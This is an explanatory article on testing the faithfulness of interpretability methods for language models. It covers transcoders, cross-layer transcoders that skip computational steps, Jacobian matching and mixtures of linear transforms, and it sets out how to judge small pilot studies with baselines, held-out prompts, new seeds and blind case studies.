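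In a separate part of the benchmark, SAE features were no better than "neurons" at locating concepts such as the carried digit in addition. Here, as in some earlier studies, "neurons" means coordinates of hidden vectors, not the hidden units of MLP layers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that researchers in a competition using the benchmark found better circuits by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects.

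### When the worse circuit scores higher

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits correctly by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size. They calculated each circuit's faithfulness from the KL divergence on one set of prompts. On new prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the model's own answer or, for the greater-than task, a valid year. They used resample ablation throughout.

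They tested circuits from four automated methods on four language-model tasks. Even when faithfulness was also measured with resampling, the circuit with the worse answers ranked as more faithful in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. The loss from choosing that circuit was usually small, averaging one or two percentage points. Some of these cases may simply reflect the difference between comparing whole distributions and comparing top answers.

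Other ablations had larger effects. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping parts in and out of known ones. On the greater-than task, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 4% of pairs with resampling and 53% with zero ablation. Choosing the wrong circuit under zero ablation led to an average loss of 26 percentage points.

They attribute this to ablation, which changes the inputs to the parts of the model that remain. A circuit can then score well because it performs well on these unusual inputs, not because it matches what the model normally does. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and restored the original activations on some connections outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections whose restoration reversed the ranking, including on new prompts. They tried up to 50 sets per pair,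 so the result shows that a suitable set usually exists, not that most sets would work. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

The measure of which circuit is "better" also relies on an ablation, so it isn't an independent check on the mechanism. Geng and colleagues partly address this by taking ten small models built to contain a known circuit and comparing each known circuit with altered versions of the same size. Under zero ablation, faithfulness was higher for the circuit with the worse answers in 0% to 77% of these comparisons, depending on the model.

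## Testing whether the stand-in works by the same steps

A stand-in can do well on every substitution test and still compute the output differently from the layer it replaces. Researchers can't check its steps directly in an ordinary language model, because they don't know the model's own steps. So they also test their methods on networks whose mechanism is known, either because they set the weights by hand or because the network's design makes its units easy to read. If a stand-in trained on such a network has the wrong mechanism, this shows that the method can produce wrong explanations, but not how often it does so in real models.

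### A repeated data point

Olah's toy model is a single layer that turns every number in its input into its absolute value:

$$y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(-x_i)$$

Each input has one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. In the training data, some inputs are random numbers between −1 and 1 and the rest are zero. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the layer's own neurons.

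Olah then replaced 5% of the data with copies of a single point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The layer has no special rule for $p$, but the transcoder learned a feature for it, which adds

$$p \cdot ReLU(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. The features for the first three inputs also changed, so that they were no longer active on $p$.

This happens because the sparsity penalty favors using fewer active features. The layer's own method needs three to reproduce $p$, while the special feature does it alone. The more often $p$ appears, the more the special feature reduces the total penalty. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that the product of the two determined whether such features formed.

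A simplified stand-in for the first three inputs shows what goes wrong. Suppose its special feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which writes equally to all three outputs. The feature for the first output is ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), and the other two outputs have matching features. Leaving negative inputs aside, this gives:

| Input | Absolute-value layer | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
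| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 0.9, 1) | (1, 0.9, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (0.4, 0, 0.4) |

The stand-in matches the real layer exactly on the repeated point and whenever only one of the three numbers is above zero. If the data are sparse, most inputs are of these kinds, so the average error is small. But lowering the second number from 1 to 0.9 changes all three of the stand-in's outputs and only one of the real layer's.

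### Matching Jacobians

Based on the third row of the table, one possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output. Comparing weights directly wouldn't work, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, reordering the neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights, changes neither the layer's output nor its Jacobian. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's writing direction times its reading direction.

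At $p$, each output of the real layer depends only on its own input, so the Jacobian for the three inputs has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All nine entries of the stand-in's Jacobian are 1. The squared differences between the two matrices' entries sum to 6, even though the reconstruction error at $p$ is zero.

Olah added this squared difference to the training loss. Computing a full Jacobian for every token would take too much compute in a large layer, but one can estimate the difference by multiplying both matrices by a random vector $v$:

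$$\lVert J_{MLP} - J_{TC} \rVert_F^2 = K\;\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J_{MLP}\,v - J_{TC}\,v \rVert^2$$

The constant $K$ depends on how one draws $v$. In the example, if one draws $v$ at random from the eight vectors whose entries are all 1 or −1, then $K = 1$. The squared difference is 12 for two of these vectors and 4 for the other six, so the average is again 6. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) had already used random vectors in this way, to train networks on a function's derivatives as well as its values. This training was meant to improve accuracy, and it helped most when data were scarce.

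In Olah's toy model, Jacobian matching removed the special feature, but the features for the three inputs stayed slightly rotated. This is one informal result on a problem that a transcoder can solve exactly. Olah asks readers to treat it like preliminary work discussed at a lab meeting.

A transcoder can also lower the new loss while keeping its special feature for $p$, by using other features to correct the slope there. For example, the feature ReLU(50x − 49.99) has a slope of 50 at x = 1 but an activation of only 0.01. An L1 penalty would barely affect such features because their activations are so small. Olah found that the tanh penalty, which depends less on the size of activations, helped significantly. Another option is to penalise each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

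Olah doesn't think a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly, because of superposition. Suppose a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things. When only this feature is active, the Jacobian should have one large singular value for the feature and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. (Each singular value measures how strongly a matrix scales inputs along a particular direction.) A transcoder that matched the small ones would reproduce side effects of compression that don't belong in the explanation.

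### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in a different way, because their features can write directly to later layers. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

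$$e = ReLU(a - b - 1), \quad f = ReLU(b - a - 1)$$
$$g = ReLU(c - d - 1), \quad h = ReLU(d - c - 1)$$

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If they are the same, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which is on only if both pairs differ:

$$i = ReLU(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed every output perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second layer read e, f, g and h, as the network does. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT replaced the two-step calculation with a lookup table. It had no active features in the second layer and produced every output from eight features in the first. Four of these each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four responded when one of the XORs was false.

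Intervening on e shows the difference. If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, then e, g and i are all 1. Setting e to 0 before the second layer reads it changes i to 0 in the real network. The circuit read from the CLT has no connection from e to i, so it predicts that i will stay at 1.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it rises only a little when an already active feature writes to more layers. The usual penalty depends on the length of the feature's writing directions joined into one vector. If a feature writes to nine layers and each direction has length 1, the joined vector has length 3, whereas nine separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total length of 9. The tanh function makes the increase even smaller for strongly active features, and in a TopK CLT the extra directions add no penalty.

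One commenter said the example would be more convincing with inputs on which the CLT gives wrong outputs, such as numbers other than 1 and −1. If a is 0.5 and the other inputs are as above, the network gives 0.5, but the CLT's training doesn't require it to do the same. The commenter cares about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange replied that such a test might also be possible in language models, and that it might relate to an unexplained finding that CLTs do badly on memorised text.

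Another commenter doubted that skipping the step matters, since a single layer could compute the same function. Lange replied that the network being explained uses two steps, and that a CLT is supposed to teach us how the network solves the task, not just reproduce its outputs. The intervention on e supports Lange, because a one-step account predicts the wrong result even on a familiar input.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

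The evidence from language models is less direct. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer, of which 12 to 15 were active on average. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer, although their layers were also trained together.

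They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B on a few dozen prompts. With per-layer transcoders, every part of the model contributed roughly equally to the output, whereas with a cross-layer transcoder, almost all the contribution came from the first two layers.

Both results fit the theory, but they are also consistent to some extent with a faithful CLT. A CLT is meant to merge repeated strengthening of the same feature across layers, so a persistent feature and a shortcut past several layers can look the same in the graph. The Gemma comparison also used stand-ins from different developers, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

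A case study of the MIT software licence, which Gemma-2-2B has memorised, gives more specific evidence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". Some late features in the per-layer transcoders promote forms of "sell". Others respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote more such verbs. Reversing the verb-list features at moderate strength changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect in a licence the researchers had made up. The verb-list features were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts with verb lists and in none of 20 control prompts.

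The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT to the verb-list features. The CLT's graph mainly connected the output to early features that identify particular words or are always active. A reader would conclude from this graph that the model looks up a memorised sentence, and from the other graph that it uses general grammar and adds a small memorised correction.

The interventions make it likely that the verb-list features capture something the model uses, in which case the CLT graph leaves out part of the mechanism. They don't show that the rest of the per-layer graph is right. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that, because the true mechanism isn't known, the CLT could be correct and the intermediate steps could be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders.

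*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* checks the weights of two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, for this problem. For each feature, Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the share of its total squared writing strength that goes to later layers. The larger this share, the less the feature's reading direction resembled that of any neuron, with correlations of −0.59 to −0.93 depending on the layer. They treat this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The evidence is weak because a feature that correctly combines neurons from several layers might not resemble any one of them either.

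### Recovering known neurons

Unlike the toy models above, the model in *Sparse Transformer* is a small language model, with five layers, trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight with the largest activations stay on for each token. Automatic descriptions of the neurons were 87% accurate, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

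*Sparse Transformer* uses the third layer to compare a transcoder with an SAE on the layer's output. Both had 8,192 features with eight active, like the layer itself. For each neuron, the researchers found the learned direction most similar to the neuron's own and averaged the cosine similarities:

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.01 | 0.038 |
| Similarity to neurons' writing directions | 0.709 | 0.465 |
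| Similarity to neurons' reading directions | 0.564 | Not applicable |

The layer's form favours the transcoder, but the test also suits the SAE, because every output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed set. The transcoder's lead doesn't depend on using exactly the layer's own sparsity rule, since it stayed ahead when both methods used other rules. With four active features, for example, similarity to the writing directions was 0.661 for the transcoder and 0.378 for the SAE. With BatchTopK, the similarities were 0.701 and 0.411.

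The transcoder's distance from the true mechanism may be the more important result for circuit work. It explained 99% of the variance and had enough features to copy every neuron, yet the average similarity between a neuron's reading direction and the closest learned one was 0.564, which corresponds to an angle of about 56 degrees. The average gives rarely active neurons the same weight as frequently active ones, so the neurons that matter most may have closer matches. But the test is lenient because it matches reading and writing directions separately, so the best matches for one neuron could come from two different features.

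Shabalin and Piotrowski also found, in a layer of Gemma 3 4B, that a stand-in can be accurate without matching the layer's mechanism. They trained an ordinary MLP with the same design and number of neurons to imitate the layer. It explained 97.7% of the variance, but 27% of the original neurons had no close copy. An MLP with an eighth as many neurons still explained 85% of the variance but copied fewer than 1% of the original neurons.

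One neuron in the original layer responds to opening brackets in asides. Shabalin and Piotrowski found no neuron with similar weights in one of the smaller copies, which reproduced much of the effect by combining neurons for dashes, commas and digits. A circuit drawn from the copy would show a dash neuron helping to produce an effect that comes from a bracket neuron in the real layer.

### Changing the sparsity penalty or the starting point

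For CLTs, Lange and colleagues consider the most promising remedy to be changing the sparsity penalty so that it adds up the lengths of a feature's writing directions instead of measuring the length of the joined vector. In the earlier example, the penalty for the feature that writes to nine layers would rise from 3 to 9, so it would no longer be lower than the penalty for nine separate features.

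They hadn't tested this, but a commenter had tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3. The number of active features varied between layers about as much as before, and the tanh penalty became harder to tune. The experiment was small and informal, and it measured only how active features were distributed, not whether the circuits became more faithful.

Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, such as five. This would prevent the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, since an 80-layer model would need about 400 sets of writing directions instead of 3,240. But a feature could still skip steps within those five layers.

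Shabalin and Piotrowski tried to keep the features of per-layer transcoders close to the layer's neurons. Starting the features' reading directions at those of neurons raised the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's from 0.225 to 0.238. Adding a loss that pulled each feature towards a combination of up to four neurons gave 0.232. Doubling the active features from 32 to 64, without either change, raised the similarity to 0.276. Making the weights more like those of neurons therefore did little to make the transcoder respond like the layer, at least to small changes in its input.

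### Linear transforms instead of features

The number of active features matters partly because it limits the rank of the transcoder's Jacobian. Each active feature responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. With 64 active features, a small change to the input can therefore affect the output in at most 64 independent ways, many fewer than in the original layer.

In 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, proposed replacing features with small matrices. Their stand-in, called a MOLT, computes

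$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

The factor containing the activation function $\phi$ determines whether transform $t$ is active and how strongly. The matrix $U_tV_t$ determines what the transform does to the input. Its rank, the number of independent directions it can pass on, ranged from 32 to 512 in the experiments.

Suppose a layer swaps two numbers whenever a third number, a flag, is 1, and outputs nothing when the flag is 0. A MOLT needs one transform, which turns on with the flag and applies a matrix that swaps the numbers. A transcoder needs four features, one for the positive values and one for the negative values of each number. Lindsey and colleagues give a similar example from addition, where transcoders learn a separate feature for each combination of digits, such as "6 + 9 ends in 5". Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically,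 so that simple transformations can do arithmetic. If so, a list of digit combinations would give the right answers but miss the structure the model uses.

On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, even the smallest MOLTs had lower reconstruction error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute, at the same L0. In the 18-layer research model, the MOLTs' Jacobians were also substantially closer to the layer's Jacobian than the transcoders' were. Transcoders became less faithful by this measure as they grew, while the faithfulness of MOLTs was more stable.

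These comparisons make MOLTs look better than they should in one respect, because there is much more to explain in one active transform than in one active feature. A transform of rank 512 can connect hundreds of input directions to hundreds of output directions, but adds only 1 to L0. Lindsey and colleagues could easily describe when a transform was active (one responded to Spanish text, for example) but had more trouble describing what it did. They had some success tracing SAE features through transforms on individual prompts. In other cases, a transform's role seemed redundant, as when a "France" transform carried information from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. So MOLTs may follow the layer's steps more closely but leave more of each step unexplained.

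### Comparing responses in a real model

Researchers can't compare directions with known ones in an ordinary language model, but they can make the same change to the original and the stand-in and compare the effects. If $\delta$ is a change to the input, the responses to compare are

$$\Delta_{model} = M(x + \delta) - M(x), \qquad \Delta_{stand\text{-}in} = S(x + \delta) - S(x)$$

Lowering the second number of $p$ by 0.1 changes the absolute-value layer's output by (0, −0.1, 0) and the stand-in's output by (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1). The cosine similarity between these changes is 0.58, but the squared error is twice the squared size of the true change, so predicting no change would have been more accurate. A study should therefore report the size of the error as well as the similarity in direction, and compare both with a prediction of no change.

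The choice of $\delta$ matters too. The model may hardly use a random direction, while the stand-in is especially sensitive to a feature's reading direction. Changing an earlier feature and letting the effect reach the layer gives more realistic inputs. The tests of the local replacement model for 18L included all three kinds of change.

For a CLT, the most useful intervention is to block what one layer passes to the next. If two layers only strengthen the same feature, the later layer should still do its part without the earlier layer's output. If the later layer uses an intermediate result, as in the XOR network, blocking that result should break the behaviour. The result is easy to block in the XOR network, where each value has its own dimension, but in a language model researchers first have to find the direction that carries it. Comparing the CLT with per-layer transcoders can suggest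 where to look, especially if a layer has many active neurons but few active CLT features.

Jacobians allow a broader comparison, because random vectors make it cheap to cover many tokens. The usual score is the cosine similarity between the two matrices, treated as long vectors. The score needs a reference point, since a transcoder with few active features can't reach 1. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ are the singular values of the layer's Jacobian in descending order, the highest possible score with $k$ active features is

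$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \cdots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}}$$

In a layer with 2,560 equal singular values, a transcoder with 64 active features could score at most 0.16. Real singular values are unequal, which raises the limit, but the limit still matters when interpreting the score of about 0.3 for an open Gemma transcoder. A low score is stronger evidence of a different mechanism if it is far below the limit. Even a perfect score shows agreement only for small changes, and the stand-in could still have different thresholds that slightly larger changes would cross.

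Inputs unlike the training data can expose those differences. For a transcoder trained on ordinary English text, these might include code, other languages or edited activations. The original layer supplies the correct output for each, so the test needs no labels. Some inputs are harder for any approximation, so it helps to compare the stand-in with a linear map and with another stand-in trained on the same data. Repeated text needs a separate test because a transcoder may have memorised it. Retraining the transcoder without a passage's duplicates would show whether a feature for that passage comes from the model or, as in Olah's example, from the repetition.

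## Judging a pilot result

A pilot, or small first study, usually covers one model and a handful of prompts or features. That can be enough to show that something is possible. For example, the 2023 experiment on Pythia-70M showed with only a few short formulas that one feature's activation can be roughly a weighted sum of others. A pilot can also refute a general claim with one clear counterexample. It can rarely show how often something happens or which of two methods is better.

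The distillation pilot on TinyStories found copied neurons, and researchers have since found them in much larger transcoders too. But the pilot's conclusion about stronger sparsity penalties didn't hold for similar student models.

Some researchers label their pilot results as preliminary. For example, Anthropic asks readers of its October 2026 *Circuits Updates* to treat the results like early experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. This label is honest, but it doesn't identify the weak conclusions. Readers can find those by checking the claim, baselines, prompts, random seeds, failures and predictions in turn.

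### The claim and its scope

The first step is to write the claim in one sentence that names the model, the layer and the kind of input. "This feature detects dates" could mean that the feature is active on dates, that it is active on nothing else, or that the model uses it to process dates. These claims fall at different points between prediction and mechanism, and each needs its own test. Unless a study states which one it is testing, readers can't tell what result would have counted against it.

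A claim about a pilot result should cover only the kinds of inputs tested. In *HeadVis*, a paper on a tool for examining attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) conclude that a head's behaviour on ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Researchers first identified one head as continuing sequences, such as days of the week, but on general text it also copied tokens, made comparisons and produced acronyms. Another head that copies the answer to a multiple-choice question also lists the elements of a list. MLP features and neurons may be less versatile than attention heads, but a study that uses a single prompt template can't rule out other roles for them.

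Claims based on virtual weights need the same care. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that many connected pairs of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were never active together in millions of tokens.

### Baselines

Five baselines cover most claims about a stand-in for an MLP layer:

| Baseline | What one can't conclude without it |
|---|---|
| The layer's mean output | That the layer's response to its input matters on these prompts |
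| A linear predictor | That the stand-in has captured anything nonlinear |
| The same number of top neurons | That a learned dictionary gives a shorter explanation than the layer itself |
| Random features | That the chosen features are better than a search would find by chance |
| A random circuit of equal size | That the choice of units matters, and not only their number |

Suppose a pilot replaces a layer with a transcoder, and the model's loss rises by 0.015 nats. That increase is small, but replacing the layer with its mean output raises the loss by only 0.05 nats, and replacing it with a linear map raises it by 0.02. The layer's response to its input therefore lowers the loss by 0.05 nats, and the linear map preserves 60% of that reduction while the transcoder preserves 70%. Most of the transcoder's success can thus be matched by a linear map, which has no features.

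Studies omit the neuron baseline more often than any other baseline, although Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of SAE features.

Comparison with random features matters because a large dictionary offers many chances to find a match by accident. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. A transcoder for GPT-2 small with 24,576 features creates the same problem. If a researcher tests every feature for a link with some concept and accepts a 5% false-positive rate, about 1,200 will pass by chance. The random features must therefore go through the same search as the trained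 ones, since comparing the best of 24,576 trained features with one random feature would prove very little.

### Held-out prompts and new seeds

Researchers choose features, thresholds and descriptions by looking at some prompts, so they need to test the result on different ones. Otherwise, a good score may only reflect how well those choices fit the prompts used to make them.

A pilot should have two held-out sets of prompts, one of the same kind as those used to find the circuit and one of a different kind. With only the first, its conclusion applies only to the prompt template. For example, the 100 greater-than prompts in the study by Dunefsky and colleagues differ only in the starting year. Holding back 20 of them would test whether a circuit works for new years, but not whether it works for "The shop was open from 1737 to 17" or for a comparison between prices.

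Retraining with a new seed tests whether a result depends on how training started. Separately trained dictionaries share only some of their features, so a circuit from one transcoder may contain units that another transcoder for the same layer lacks. Without a second run, one can't attribute those units to the model. The second run should lead to the same predictions about the model, even if its features aren't identical. A researcher who can't train another transcoder can check the result with a different public one.

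### Errors and failures

A circuit study should report how much of the layer's output the stand-in fails to reproduce and how much of the behaviour passes through the error nodes. If error nodes account for 40% of the influence on the answer, the features may still be relevant, but the result doesn't show that they are the whole mechanism.

A pilot report should also say how many cases the researchers tried. Three readable circuits from three attempts are stronger evidence for the method than three from forty. Without the number of attempts, a list of successes supports only the claim that such circuits exist.

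Dunefsky and colleagues handled one failure in their greater-than test well by showing the results both with and without the "bad feature" behind a sudden drop. This MLP10 feature raises the scores of all year endings about equally. If they had shown only the curve without it, readers would have thought the transcoder's features worked together better than they do.

### A prediction that could fail

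The last step is to predict something the study hasn't yet measured, then test the prediction. A good prediction states the direction of the effect, its rough size and the result that would count as a failure. Tigges and colleagues listed three results that would have counted against neurons as units of explanation. One was that neurons take extreme values on inputs too varied for any short description to cover.

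In one of their tests, a model that saw only a neuron's description wrote new passages to activate it. These passages activated neurons more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that was only close to the right one would probably not have produced such strong activations. The test doesn't show whether other kinds of text also activate the neuron.

A claim about mechanism also needs an intervention on the original model, because changing a feature inside the transcoder only shows what the transcoder does. Researchers can subtract the feature's contribution from the original layer's output and compare the effect with that of subtracting a random feature's contribution of the same size. Without such a test, they can say that the feature accompanies the behaviour but not that it helps produce it.

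Researchers can also compare the result with earlier findings if they choose a behaviour whose mechanism is partly known, as Goodfire did with the greater-than task.

### The blind studies

Dunefsky and colleagues built a prediction that could fail into the design of their case studies. They chose random features from a transcoder for the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what activates each one from its connections. (The paper gives the number of studies as nine in one place and eight in another.) Researchers who have already read the text that activates a feature may look only for connections that fit it, or overlook spurious ones. The rules were therefore:

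- The researchers may not see the text of any prompt, and refer to prompts and tokens by number.
- They may use a prompt to compute activations and circuits, as long as its text stays hidden.
- They may use anything that doesn't depend on a prompt, such as de-embeddings and the fixed weights between features.

One study traced what contributed to feature 355's activation of 11.91 at token 37 of prompt 5701. At token 37 itself, the main contributors were two layer-0 features whose de-embeddings were variants of the semicolon. At token 36, a contributing feature's top tokens were years such as 1973 and 1966. The layer-6 surname feature described earlier contributed at token 35, and a feature whose top token was an opening bracket contributed at token 31.

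In order, this gives a bracket, some unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon. The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations. A second prompt gave a similar pattern, along with a feature for words like "Retrieved" and "Springer". They looked at the text only after this. The strongest examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", the passage they had been tracing.

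The hypothesis was specific and could easily have been wrong. A large but useless virtual weight, for example, could have led to the wrong words, and reading the text would have exposed the mistake.

However, the rules still let the researchers in effect reconstruct part of the hidden prompt. Layer-0 features mostly respond to single tokens, so the de-embeddings of the active ones reveal much of the text. In this study, the semicolon, the year and the bracket all came from active layer-0 features. Only the surname came from following fixed connections down from a higher layer.

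Six of the studies used a *restricted* form, in which the researcher gets no information about which layer-0 features are active on a prompt and so must rely more on fixed weights. A success in this form is better evidence that the weights themselves describe the feature.

Even a perfect guess in either form would show only what activates the feature, not that GPT-2's own layer detects citations this way or that later layers use the result. The check also relied on the strongest examples, so it couldn't show whether the feature is active on other semicolons. To test this, one could predict, before reading any text, that the feature will be active in "(Brown, 1990; Jones, 1992)" and inactive in "It rained; we left". One could then remove the feature's contribution from the original layer and test whether a surname becomes less likely after the semicolon.

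Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that a few qualitative case studies are limited evidence and that a more systematic analysis would make their results stronger.

### What fifty features can show

A blind rating in the same paper shows how little one can learn from a small sample about a difference between methods. The researchers took 50 random features from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE on the same layer's input. They shuffled the features and judged each by the text that activated it most, without knowing which method it came from.

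| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

The shares of interpretable features are 82% and 76%, a difference of 6 percentage points. The standard error of this difference, which measures how much it would typically vary between random samples of this size, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{50} + \frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{50}} \approx 0.08$$

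or about 8 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −10 to +22 points, so the data don't separate the methods. If the true shares really were 82% and 76%, a study would need about 720 features per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of features are about equally interpretable and that using transcoders doesn't seem to reduce interpretability. But their sample is too small to show an advantage or rule out a disadvantage. The interval is consistent with transcoder features being interpretable up to 10 points less often.

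The difference is larger when we count only the interpretable features that depend on context. Among the interpretable features, 6 from the transcoder and 16 from the SAE were "context-free", meaning they seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. Excluding these leaves 35 for the transcoder and 22 for the SAE. This difference of 26 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10, is hard to attribute to the sampling of features alone. But it is one of several comparisons we could make from the table, so it is best treated as a hypothesis to test on a new sample.

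Neither standard error accounts for differences between training runs. The researchers rated features from one transcoder and one SAE, so rating thousands more from the same two would not show whether the methods differ in general.

### Two pilots on GPT-2

The same questions apply to a project by David, who tried to explain individual predictions of GPT-2 small with SAE features. David scored each feature's contribution to the loss by gradient times input, following *Sparse Feature Circuits*. As a first check, this method recovered a chain of features for words beginning with C that an earlier method had found on the prompt "Copyright (C".

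David then took the highest-scoring feature on each of five prompts and looked at which tokens it promoted there:

| Prompt | Model's top token | What the top feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing brackets and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
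| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Code |

By David's count, only the first and fourth features predicted the model's top token. The features feeding into those two didn't help explain the predictions. David lists three for each, two with no clear meaning and one that promoted casual exclamations. Two of the three were the same for the bracket and for "question", which suggests that they contribute to many predictions without explaining either of these two.

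David concludes that SAE circuits built from local approximations can't fully explain such predictions, and that approximations spanning several layers are probably needed. The results support only the narrower claim that this method, with these SAEs, gave no readable explanation of these five predictions. This negative result is useful because it contradicts any claim that the method routinely explains ordinary predictions.

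Five prompts are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably. Even if they were a random sample, two successes in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Several of the prompts are also famous phrases that the model has probably memorised, so they may not be representative. The count also depends on judgement, since a more lenient reader might accept "surnames of various Michaels" as at least a partial explanation of "Jordan".

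David argues that if the final feature doesn't explain the prediction, nothing upstream of it can. This holds only if that feature accounts for most of the prediction. Unless we know how much of the total comes from that feature and how much comes from the SAE errors, we can't rule out that the explanation lies in the second to tenth features.

The recommendation to span layers has the least support. It is based on a comparison with Anthropic's account of addition, which used a different model, different prompts and a different kind of dictionary. Running per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same five prompts would isolate the effect of spanning layers. If the cross-layer graph were more readable, one would also need to check that this wasn't just because it omitted steps.

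*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 17 November 2026) describes another approach to the same goal in GPT-2. The design replaces both the attention layers and the MLP layers with transcoders to find the features behind a chosen behaviour. It uses one type of transcoder for MLP layers, another for the information that attention heads copy, and a third for the queries and keys that determine where each head attends.

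The third type addresses a gap in the methods that hold attention patterns fixed. It represents a token's query and key each as a sum of about 10 to 20 active features, with fewer in early layers. The attention score is the dot product of query and key, divided by 8. It therefore splits into terms for pairs of features:

$$\frac{a_i\,a_j\,(u_i \cdot u_j)}{8}$$

Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activation and writing direction of a query feature, and $a_j$ and $u_j$ are those of a key feature. If the activations are 3 and 2 and the dot product is 4, the pair adds 3 to the score. In principle, a circuit can then include why a head attends to a particular token.

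This decomposition is exact for the reconstructed score, so by itself it supports only a claim about the stand-in. Replacing everything at once also makes errors harder to trace, because a wrong attention pattern sends the wrong information to every later MLP transcoder. A convincing circuit from this design would need separate tests that use only one type of transcoder, as well as an intervention on GPT-2 itself, such as removing a query feature's direction and checking whether the original head stops attending to the predicted token.

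### Audit checklists

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for the field to agree on checks of this kind. It describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn the same mathematical operations. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

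Their proposal includes four general guidelines, which one can apply to David's pilot:

| Problem | Guideline | David's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation fails on broader data | Test altered inputs and held-out data | Five prompts, without altered versions |
| Researchers show only favourable examples | Use random or complete samples and report negative cases | Reports the failures, but the prompts are not a random sample |
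| There is no sanity check | Run the method on a null baseline, such as a random model | Recovers one known chain of features, with no null baseline |
| The evidence is only correlational | Ablate or patch | Measures what the features promote, but estimates the edges from gradients |

These guidelines overlap with the steps for judging a pilot, but don't cover neurons, training seeds or reconstruction errors, all of which matter for learned dictionaries. Lan and colleagues add an easily forgotten check for cases where a feature should be active but isn't. A feature for a general concept can fail to activate when a more specific feature activates instead, a problem called absorption. Reading the examples that activate a feature most strongly will never reveal this. To check the citation feature, one would collect citations with semicolons and count how many activate it.

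Lan and colleagues say that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and shouldn't serve as definitive checklists of correctness. Passing such a checklist could give a study a false sense of rigour. For example, the cross-layer transcoder for the XOR network would have beaten any random baseline, and ablating its own features would have looked convincing. Only an intervention on the step the transcoder had skipped exposed the problem, so an auditor has to check which intervention a study used as well as whether it used one.

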